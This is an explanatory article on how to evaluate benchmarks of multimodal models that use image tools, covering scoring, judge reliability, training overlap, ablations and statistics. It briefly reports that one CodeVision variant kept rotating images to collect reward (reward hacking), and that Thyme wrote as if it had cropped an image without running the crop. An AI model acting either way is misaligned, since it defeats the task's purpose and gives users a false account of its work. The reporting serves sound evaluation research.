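Comparing calls works poorly for image operations because many different sequences produce the same picture. Suppose a page is on its side and the reference corrects it with one 270° rotation. A model that rotates it by 90° and then by 180° gets the same image, but the program can match at most one of its two calls, and the other lowers precision. If the page is upside down and the reference rotates it by 180°, a horizontal flip followed by a vertical flip also corrects it, but neither call gets credit because flipping and rotating are different tools.

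Crops cause a similar problem. A model can crop before or after it rotates, as with the tiny word in MVToolBench, and the correct coordinates depend on the order. If the reference uses the other order, the model's crop may not match. Even if both calls match, their order differs from the reference's, so order consistency is zero.

In M³-Bench's task with the animals, a model's score can fall to 0.4 without any mistake. If the model runs the detector and then makes the four crops one after another, it produces the same cutouts as the reference. But the reference makes all four crops in one step, while the model takes four, so that step gets a coherence of 1/4. Weighted by the number of calls, the whole run scores (1 × 1 + 4 × 0.25) ÷ 5 = 0.4. Parallel calls save time, so the score is useful as a measure of efficiency.

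Text similarity can also reward wrong calls. "Rotate by 90" and "rotate by 270" are nearly the same text, but on a sideways page one makes it upright and the other turns it upside down. Coordinates raise the same problem, since a sentence encoder isn't designed to measure how much two boxes overlap. For models that write code, the tool's name doesn't help with scoring. In VisualToolBench, 92% of GPT-5's calls went to the one tool that runs image code.

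The alternative is to check the resulting image against the canonical view, as Guo, Hong and colleagues did for their training data. With a fixed list of tools, the harness doesn't even have to compare pixels. It can record how far each image is turned counter-clockwise (*r*) and whether it is mirrored, and update the record after every call:

| Call | New turn | Mirrored |
|---|---|---|
| Rotate counter-clockwise by θ | *r* + θ | no change |
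| Flip horizontally | −*r* | switches |
| Flip vertically | 180° − *r* | switches |

The harness counts turns modulo 360°, and the image is upright when *r* is 0 and it isn't mirrored. For the sideways page, *r* starts at 90°. Rotating by 270°, or by 90° and then 180°, brings *r* to 360°, which is 0, so both routes score the same. The harness can also use this record to convert crop boxes back to the canonical view. With code as tool, the harness can't track the separate operations, so it has to compare the output image with the original, allowing for small differences from resizing or compression.

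Checking the image also catches cases where the model names the right operation but the resulting image is wrong. *See2Think* (2026) reports that models can often choose a relevant visual operation, but that producing a faithful image remains a major bottleneck.

The builder still has to decide which image counts. If any upright image is enough, a model that tries every orientation gets full credit, even if it never notices which one is right. If only the last image counts, a model that reads the text and then looks at another part of the page unfairly loses credit. One solution is to record whether the target was ever upright and legible, and report that next to the answer. A wrong answer then points to a reading error if the model had a legible image, and to a failure in using the tools if it didn't. VisualToolBench could divide its perception errors this way for tasks that depend on a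 known region.

Not every task has a single correct image. *VTC-Bench* has 680 questions built around the operations of the OpenCV image library, with about five tool calls each. Its mathematics tasks require drawing extra lines on a geometric figure, and several different lines may be useful. A dark photo can be legible at many levels of brightness. Web searches produce no image to check. For such steps, a benchmark builder can score the answer or use a judge instead.

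### How reliable the judge models are

VisualToolBench uses o4-mini as its judge. Scale Labs reports that o4-mini agrees with human graders on about 88% of checklist items, including over 90% of objective items and about 78% of subjective ones. This is useful evidence, but the human graders also wrote the tasks, and the responses they graded came from o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. The agreement rate therefore doesn't measure how well o4-mini handles the style of newer models, and some of the answers it graded were its own.

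When most items have the same result, raw agreement also overstates how well a judge performs. If people accept 70% of the items, a judge that accepts everything agrees with them 70% of the time. A measure corrected for chance, such as Cohen's kappa, would avoid this.

Agreement on single items also overstates how reliable the judge's verdict on a whole task is. Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time on each item, with independent errors, and a response must satisfy three critical items to pass. The judge will pass a response that satisfies all three only 73% of the time (0.9³), and will pass one that satisfies only two 8% of the time (0.1 × 0.9²). These two kinds of error can cancel out in the overall pass rate even when many individual verdicts are wrong. Builders should therefore also have people grade whole tasks and report how often the judge reaches the same verdict.

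Zhou and colleagues argue against using judge models to compare calls because judges favour models with similar training, give too much credit for long explanations, rarely check a call's arguments, and fill gaps in the evidence from their own knowledge. A judge also leaves no record of which calls it matched. These are good reasons to use their matching program instead, but M³-Bench still relies on judges for two of its eight measures.

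For open-ended tasks, the benchmark uses a panel of four judge models, discards the highest and lowest scores, and averages the other two. If the judges give 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, the result is 0.55. This limits the influence of one biased judge, but it doesn't help if the judges share a bias. The pool of judges includes models from the GPT, Gemini and Grok families, which also supply the highest-scoring models on the benchmark.

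The instructions for task completion give up to 3 points for the plan, 3 for the tool use and 4 for the result. A model with a good plan and good tool use can therefore get 6 out of 10 even if its result is useless. The judges also score without the reference answer, so they may accept a wrong price or a misidentified fish if the response looks plausible.

The evidence for this panel is weaker than for VisualToolBench's judge, because the human study by Zhou and colleagues doesn't compare the judges' scores with human scores. It covers the reference trajectories and the similarity cut-offs, which they chose to match people's ratings of 40 pairs of calls. Exact match on OWLViz needs no judge, but it rejects correct answers that are worded differently. Having people grade a sample of the answers on which the two OWLViz measures disagree would show which measure is more accurate.

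## Checking whether tools, training or chance explain a score

Guo and colleagues made CodeVision-7B by further training Qwen2.5-VL-7B. CodeVision-7B scores 60.1 on MVToolBench, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores 18.1. The gain could come from the image tools or from training on tasks very similar to the test. Smaller gains on smaller test sets can also be due to chance.

### How CodeVision learned to use tools

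Training had two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate about 5,000 trajectories produced by GPT-5. These included tasks that needed no tool, one tool or several, and tasks that required repeated cropping or recovery from an error.

In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model practised on about 40,000 items, with eight attempts at each, and the training reinforced the attempts that earned the most reward. A label on each item lists the tools it requires, chosen from three rotations, two flips and a crop, or states that it requires none. With the published weights, the reward is

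reward = *correct answer* + 0.1 × *format* + *required tools* + 0.2 × *optional tools* − 0.5 × *penalties*.

The model gets 1 point for a correct answer and up to 1 more for using the required tools, divided equally among them. A correct rotation or flip gets its full share, while a crop gets a fraction that depends on how much it overlaps the target. An optional tool, such as a contrast filter, gets a bonus if attempts with it succeeded more often than attempts without it, and at most one attempt without it succeeded. The model is penalized if it takes more than one turn beyond the number of required tools, answers correctly from a crop that barely overlaps the target, or rotates or flips an image that needs no tools.

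CodeVision's training rewards tool calls even when the model could have managed without them, so the calls in its trajectories don't prove that it needed the tools. Suppose a sideways page needs a rotation and a crop. A model that correctly reads a tiny line of text on the page without editing the image gets a reward of 1.1. A model that gives the same answer after a correct rotation and a crop with an overlap of 0.4 gets 1.8, plus a bonus if it follows the exact sequence.

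### Training and test side by side

| | Training data | MVToolBench |
|---|---|---|
| Transformations | three rotations and two flips | the same five |
| Text to crop | regions covering at most 0.01% of the image | words covering less than 0.01%, and similarly small lines and paragraphs |
| Source of photographs with text | HierText, among others | HierText |
| Tools required | rotation, flip or crop, alone or combined | rotation or flip, plus a crop |

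Guo and colleagues don't state in the paper or its supplement that the training and test images are different. They may have kept the two sets separate without mentioning it. The next place to look for lists of the image files is the code repository linked in the paper. Until someone compares such lists, it is unknown whether the sets overlap.

If some test photographs were also in the training data, the model could have memorised their text. Even if the photographs were entirely separate, CodeVision was trained on the same kind of picture, with text of the same size and the same five transformations. Drawing training and test data from one source is common and acceptable, but it gives CodeVision an advantage over Gemini 2.5 Pro, which presumably had no such training.

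Training may also explain some of the score on the rotated OCRBench. The reinforcement-learning data includes questions about documents (DocVQA) and about text in photographs (TextVQA), and OCRBench tests the same skills.

To rule out shared images, CwI-Bench, the set of visual computations by Yang and colleagues, takes its training and test photographs from different parts of the COCO collection. An automated check confirmed that no photograph is in both. Each kind of task has 60 items for training, 50 for choosing between versions of a method, and 100 for the final test.

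The same study shows that familiarity with the type of task alone can raise a model's score by more than 20 points, even when the training and test items share no images. Yang and colleagues let models attempt the training items, study their own failures and write short notes on how to solve each kind of task. They then added the notes to the prompt without changing the models' weights. On the test photographs, Qwen3.5-27B rose from 32.6% to 55.9% and GPT-5.6-luna from 43.0% to 66.6%.

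CodeVision's gain on MVToolBench shows that the training taught a small model to do this type of task well. It doesn't show how the model would handle small text from another source, a page tilted by 20°, or a picture that is both sideways and mirrored. The sideways, mirrored picture would be an especially good test if the training data never combined a rotation with a flip.

### What the ablations show

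An ablation removes one part of a method to measure its contribution. Guo and colleagues trained versions of CodeVision-7B without the strategy reward, which covers the required and optional tools, and without the penalties:

| | MVToolBench | V* | OCRBench, vertical flip | ChartQAPro, horizontal flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 18.1 | 74.6 | 17.0 | 19.5 |
| Supervised training only | 26.6 | 71.7 | 35.8 | 20.9 |
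| Without the strategy reward | 50.7 | 78.5 | 61.5 | 28.9 |
| Without the penalties | 55.9 | 71.2 | 66.3 | 24.3 |
| Full training | 60.1 | 83.7 | 67.4 | 30.1 |

On MVToolBench, supervised training accounts for 8.5 points of the 42.0-point gain and reinforcement learning for the other 33.5. Most of the reinforcement learning gain doesn't depend on the strategy reward, because training only on outcomes and penalties gained 24.1 points and the strategy reward added 9.4. Guo and colleagues nonetheless conclude that a simple reward for correct answers is insufficient for learning complex tool use. Supervised training matters beyond its own 8.5 points, because reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model produced no meaningful improvement.

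The table above leaves out the paper's "Rot180" columns, which probably show 90° results. The supervised model scores 57.0 in the OCRBench column, while the base model scores 70.2 at 90° and 58.0 at 180°. Supervised training therefore lowered the score by about 13 points if the 57.0 is a 90° result, but made almost no difference if it is a 180° result.

All the trained versions could write and run code, so the ablations compare ways of training and don't measure what the tools contribute. Guo and colleagues also don't report repeated training runs, and results can vary by chance from one run to another. Yang and colleagues ran their procedure three times per task with Qwen3.5-27B. On the items used to choose between versions, the average run gained 19.7 points and the best run for each task gained 27.5. The chosen versions gained 23.3 points on separate test items. Some decline is normal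 when researchers choose the best version on one set of items and test it on another.

### Why a test needs upright images

Removing the penalties lowers CodeVision's score by 4.2 points on MVToolBench and by 12.5 on V*, where it then scores below its base model. Unnecessary rotation would do more damage on V*, because its images are upright while every MVToolBench image is rotated or flipped. The larger drop on V* is consistent with that explanation, but the penalties also discourage pointless cropping, so the scores alone aren't enough to determine the cause.

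The version of the model without penalties kept rotating an image after straightening it. Guo and colleagues call this reward hacking, which means collecting reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task.

A benchmark with no upright images can't measure how often a model wrongly rotates them. Suppose 50 of 1,000 phone photos are rotated, and a model corrects 80% of those but also rotates 5% of the upright ones. It corrects 40 photos and wrongly rotates about 48, leaving about 58 badly oriented photos instead of 50. On a benchmark containing only rotated images, the same model would score 80%.

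The published results suggest that the fully trained CodeVision-7B doesn't have this problem. On upright images it scores 0.8 points higher than its base model on OCRBench and 1.8 points higher on ChartQAPro. Guo and colleagues don't give upright scores on these two benchmarks for the version without penalties.

Testing on upright images also distinguishes better handling of orientation from general improvement. CodeVision-32B gains 5.1 points over its base model on upright charts (from 52.3 to 57.4) and an average of 20.7 points across the five transformations (from 33.0 to 53.7). About 15.6 points of the larger gain are therefore specific to altered orientation, and the rest could come from better chart reading.

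A benchmark builder can mix upright copies of the images into the test without marking them as upright, then report how often the model rotates or flips them and how often this turns a right answer into a wrong one. An upright photo of a bookshelf is a harder control, because the titles run along the spines and may lead a model to rotate the whole picture.

### The evidence that the skill carries over

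Guo and colleagues offer several results as evidence that CodeVision learned more than its training tasks. One is that it used image operations that never appeared in the reinforcement-learning data. In one trajectory it combined five operations, three of which were not in that data.

This is an advantage over a fixed list of tools, but the evidence is limited. The reward included a bonus for correct answers that used optional tools, so the training encouraged such experiments. Guo and colleagues don't report how much accuracy the extra operations added on any benchmark.

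V* and HR-Bench test small details in upright pictures, so they are less like the training tasks. CodeVision-7B beats its base model by 9.1 points on V*, 6.2 on HR-Bench 4K and 4.7 on HR-Bench 8K. But the control model in *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, which also started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, does about as well without ever having seen a tool call:

| | V* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
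| CodeVision-7B | 83.7 | 75.6 | 72.2 |
| Control model without tools | 83.2 | 77.3 | 72.5 |

The scores come from different evaluation harnesses, so gaps of a point or two aren't meaningful. The control model was trained on about 53,000 worked examples and 30,000 reinforcement-learning items, all of them text-only reasoning. Since text-only training can produce the same scores, these benchmarks can't show that CodeVision's tool skills transferred to new tasks.

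*CodeV* (Hou, Xu and colleagues, 2025; CVPR 2026) reports an ablation with a similar result for a different model with a confusingly similar name, also built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The base model averaged 62.8 on the paper's perception benchmarks. Reinforcement learning without prior supervised training raised this to 67.0, even though the model almost stopped using tools along the way. The full CodeV reached 69.7, so more than half of the total gain was possible with hardly any tool use. *Thinking Once Is Enough* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from earlier studies in which training on text-only reasoning already produced strong gains.

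The same method also raised the MVToolBench scores of two other base models, Qwen3-VL-8B from 19.7 to 62.7 and Qwen3-VL-32B from 28.6 to 65.4. Large gains on all three models make a lucky training run an unlikely explanation. But the similarity between training and test is the same in all three cases, so these results can't rule it out as an explanation.

### Whether the compared models had tools

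Guo and colleagues don't say whether GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the base models could run code during the tests. If these models couldn't, the gap between them and CodeVision reflects both tool access and training.

Thyme, the only outside model in the comparison that was built to write code, scored 24.2 on MVToolBench. Hou and colleagues found that Thyme called a visual tool in fewer than 10% of its attempts on V* and HR-Bench 4K, and that it often wrote as if it had a cropped image without running the crop. The analysis of tool calls in *With Tools or Because of Tools?* covers about 800 answers by Thyme and about 28,000 by DeepEyesV2. Unless sideways images prompted Thyme to use its tools far more often, its 24.2 is close to a score without tools, so it is weak evidence that code alone is worth little.

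Testing the base model and the trained model, each with code on and off, would separate the explanations. If CodeVision still scored near 60 with code off, it would have learned to read small sideways text directly. If its score fell to around 18, nearly all of its gain would depend on running the tools. However, a model trained to use tools may also do badly without them because the situation is unfamiliar, so a drop can overstate how much the tools contribute.

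### Whether models use what their tools return

An alternative is to leave the tools on and corrupt their output. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* did this for six models by replacing every crop they requested with a crop of the same shape from somewhere else in the image. These are the V* results:

| | Without tools | With tools | With random crops | Share of random-crop runs that hit the call limit |
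|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.8 | 0% |
| Thyme | 80.2 | 83.2 | 82.2 | 0% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2 | 84.8 | 82.7 | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0 | 86.4 | 38.2 | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2 | 91.1 | 30.4 | 59.2% |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3 | 87.8 | 23.6 | 84.8% |

DeepEyes scored as well with useless crops as with the ones it requested, so its accuracy on these questions didn't depend on them. Mini-o3 clearly used its crops. It often identified them as wrong and kept requesting better ones until it ran out of calls. Its score fell by 64.2 points with the useless crops but by only 5.5 points without any tools, so the larger drop doesn't measure how much cropping contributes. When the researchers forced the models to answer at the call limit, accuracy partly recovered but stayed well below the normal level. *See2Think* also reports that bad tool images can lower scores where good ones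 add little.

Thyme's results show that comparing scores with and without tools measures more than the effect of the tools. Thyme gains 3.0 points with tools here, but loses 1.1 on the same benchmark in *With Tools or Because of Tools?* On HR-Bench 8K, it scores 68.2 without tools, 73.0 with them and 74.1 when random crops replace its own, so the content of the crops can't explain the gain. Switching the tools off also changes the prompt, which is the more likely cause of a score difference when a model rarely calls a tool.

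The same audit measures the effect of single calls. Before and after a call, the researchers calculate the model's confidence gap, which is its probability for the right option minus its probability for the strongest wrong one. They do this once with the real crop and once with a random crop after the same call, and define

visual evidence gain = gap after the real crop − gap after the random crop.

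DeepEyes's gap grew by an average of 0.412 after a real crop and 0.359 after a random one. About 87% of the increase therefore occurred regardless of what the crop contained, so making a call may itself raise the model's confidence. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the gap grew by 0.200 with real crops and 0.001 with random ones, so nearly all of the increase came from the crop's content. However, the model made 64% of its calls when its gap was already above 0.95, and it gained almost nothing from them.

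Hou and colleagues check whether the model looked at the right part of the image. They show GPT-4o the question and each crop, and count the tool use as faithful if any crop contains any of the objects the question is about. Among correct answers on V*, tool use was faithful in 57% of cases for DeepEyes and 43% for Pixel Reasoner. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) turns the same idea into a benchmark, ViEBench, which sorts models' results into four groups by whether the answer is right and whether it is based on the right region.

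A model can crop the right region without needing the crop to answer. DeepEyes's crops contained a target in 57% of its correct answers, but replacing them with random crops didn't lower its score. CodeV's faithfulness rate is 1.3 to 2 times that of the other tool-using models, and it scores 84.8 on V*. However, its training reward came from a judge model that assessed each crop with nearly the same question used in the faithfulness check, so the training resembled the test, as it did for CodeVision. The result shows that CodeV learned to crop the right region, but not that its answers depend on the crop.

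Comparing answers question by question gives another view. According to *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, DeepEyesV2 or the tool-free control model could solve 93.2% of DeepEyesV2's tool-solved problems without tools. For Thyme the figure is 96.0%. These figures are somewhat generous to the runs without tools, which had two chances at each problem. The direct comparison for DeepEyesV2, on questions where it called a tool, has no such advantage:

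| | Right without tools | Wrong without tools |
|---|---|---|
| Right with tools | 52.3% | 9.3% |
| Wrong with tools | 9.4% | 29.0% |

With tools, 9.3% of the answers changed from wrong to right and 9.4% from right to wrong, so the total score hardly moved. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs. Repeating the tool-free run would show how many.

*Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels* (2026) compared a model trained with the images its tools produced to one trained with a short text saying that the image had been left out. The model given text did at least as well. However, the model given images had stopped using tools by step 300, so this was partly a comparison with a failed training run. According to the paper, others have kept such training stable by using more supervised examples beforehand.

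These audits mostly concern crops on questions that the models can often answer without tools. On MVToolBench, by contrast, the base model missed 81.9% of the questions. CodeVision-7B must have solved at least 42.0 ÷ 81.9, or about 51%, of those, and its tools may well have been essential for many of them. A builder could test this by having the harness return the image unchanged whenever the model requests a rotation, and require an answer after a fixed number of calls. If accuracy stays the same, the model didn't need the rotations.

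### Sampling error on small test sets

Even a clean comparison can mislead if the test has few images. On the 60 rotated-text images in TIR-Bench, Li and colleagues report 53.3% for o3 with code and 63.3% for PyVision, which is 32 and 38 correct answers. Another 60 images of the same kind would give somewhat different scores. A 95% confidence interval indicates how far the score could plausibly be from the one the model would get on an unlimited supply of such images. For a score *p* on *n* images, Wilson's formula gives

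interval = [*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

| | Correct | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 without code | 5 of 60 | 8.3% | 4% to 18% |
| o3 with code | 32 of 60 | 53.3% | 41% to 65% |
| PyVision | 38 of 60 | 63.3% | 51% to 74% |

The gain that o3 makes with code is far too large to be chance. PyVision's lead over o3 is only six images.

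For scores that aren't close to 0% or 100%, a simpler formula is accurate enough:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

GPT-5's score of 0.41 on the 50 sideways photographs in RotBench has a margin of error of about ±0.14. RotBench reports a much smaller figure, ±0.03, because it measures the variation between repeated runs on the same photographs. That variation shows how consistent the model is on those 50 photographs, but not how well it would do on 50 others. The simple formula behind the ±0.14 margin fails for scores near 0 or 1. It gives a perfect score a margin of zero, while Wilson's formula gives 50 correct answers out of 50 an interval of 0.93 to 1.00.

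Guo and colleagues don't give the number of questions in MVToolBench, so readers can't calculate the margin of error for its scores. With 500 questions, a score near 58% would have a margin of about 4 points, roughly the difference that the penalties make. The 42-point gain would exceed the margin with any reasonable number of questions.

For a score near 50%, a margin of ±5 points requires about 385 images, and ±3 requires about 1,070. Rotated copies don't count as new images. Sixty photographs in five orientations give 300 test items, but if the text in a photograph is illegible, it is illegible in all five. To calculate an interval for the average score, a builder can draw photographs at random with replacement, keep all the versions of each one drawn, recompute the score, and repeat a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the recomputed scores is the interval.

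### Comparing two models on the same images

The overlap between the intervals for o3 and PyVision doesn't show whether one is better, because both models answered the same 60 questions. Only the images on which they disagree help to rank them. The exact form of McNemar's test, a paired test, calculates how likely a split at least this uneven would be if each model were equally likely to be right on each of those images.

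Li and colleagues publish totals, not the answers to each question. Several patterns would fit the totals of 38 and 32:

| Both right | Only PyVision right | Only o3 right | Both wrong | Probability under coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 6 | 0 | 22 | 0.03 |
| 30 | 8 | 2 | 20 | 0.11 |
| 22 | 16 | 10 | 12 | 0.33 |

In the first row, PyVision solves every image o3 solves, plus six more. If a coin toss decided each of those six, all would favour the same model with a probability of 2 × 0.5⁶, or about 0.03, which would count as evidence of a real difference at the usual threshold of 0.05. In the last row, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 10 would occur by chance about a third of the time. The published scores are identical in every row, so telling these cases apart requires the item-level results.

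Sometimes the totals are enough to show that a difference is unlikely to be chance, even without per-image results. o3 solved 5 images without code and 32 with it. In the least favourable case, none of the 5 are among the 32, so the two conditions disagree on 37 images, with 32 solved only with code and 5 only without it. If each disagreement were equally likely to go either way, the probability of such an uneven split would be below 1 in 100,000.

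A paired test accounts only for chance in the choice of images. It can't correct for a different prompt, a different service or overlap with the training data.

### A checklist for a published score

1. Did the researchers test the same model with tools on and off, through the same service and with the same image sizes? If other models are in the table, could they use tools, and how often did they?
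2. Does the training data share images, sources or transformations with the test? If nobody states a split, treat the overlap as unknown.
3. Is there a comparison model that had similar training without tools?
4. Are there scores for upright copies of the same images, and a count of how often the model rotated them needlessly?
5. What happens to the score when the harness returns a wrong crop or an unrotated image?
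6. How many different original images are there, and is the printed margin for new images or only for repeated runs?
7. Are the answers to each question available for a paired test?
8. Do figures that appear in more than one table agree, and does the robustness average leave out the upright images?
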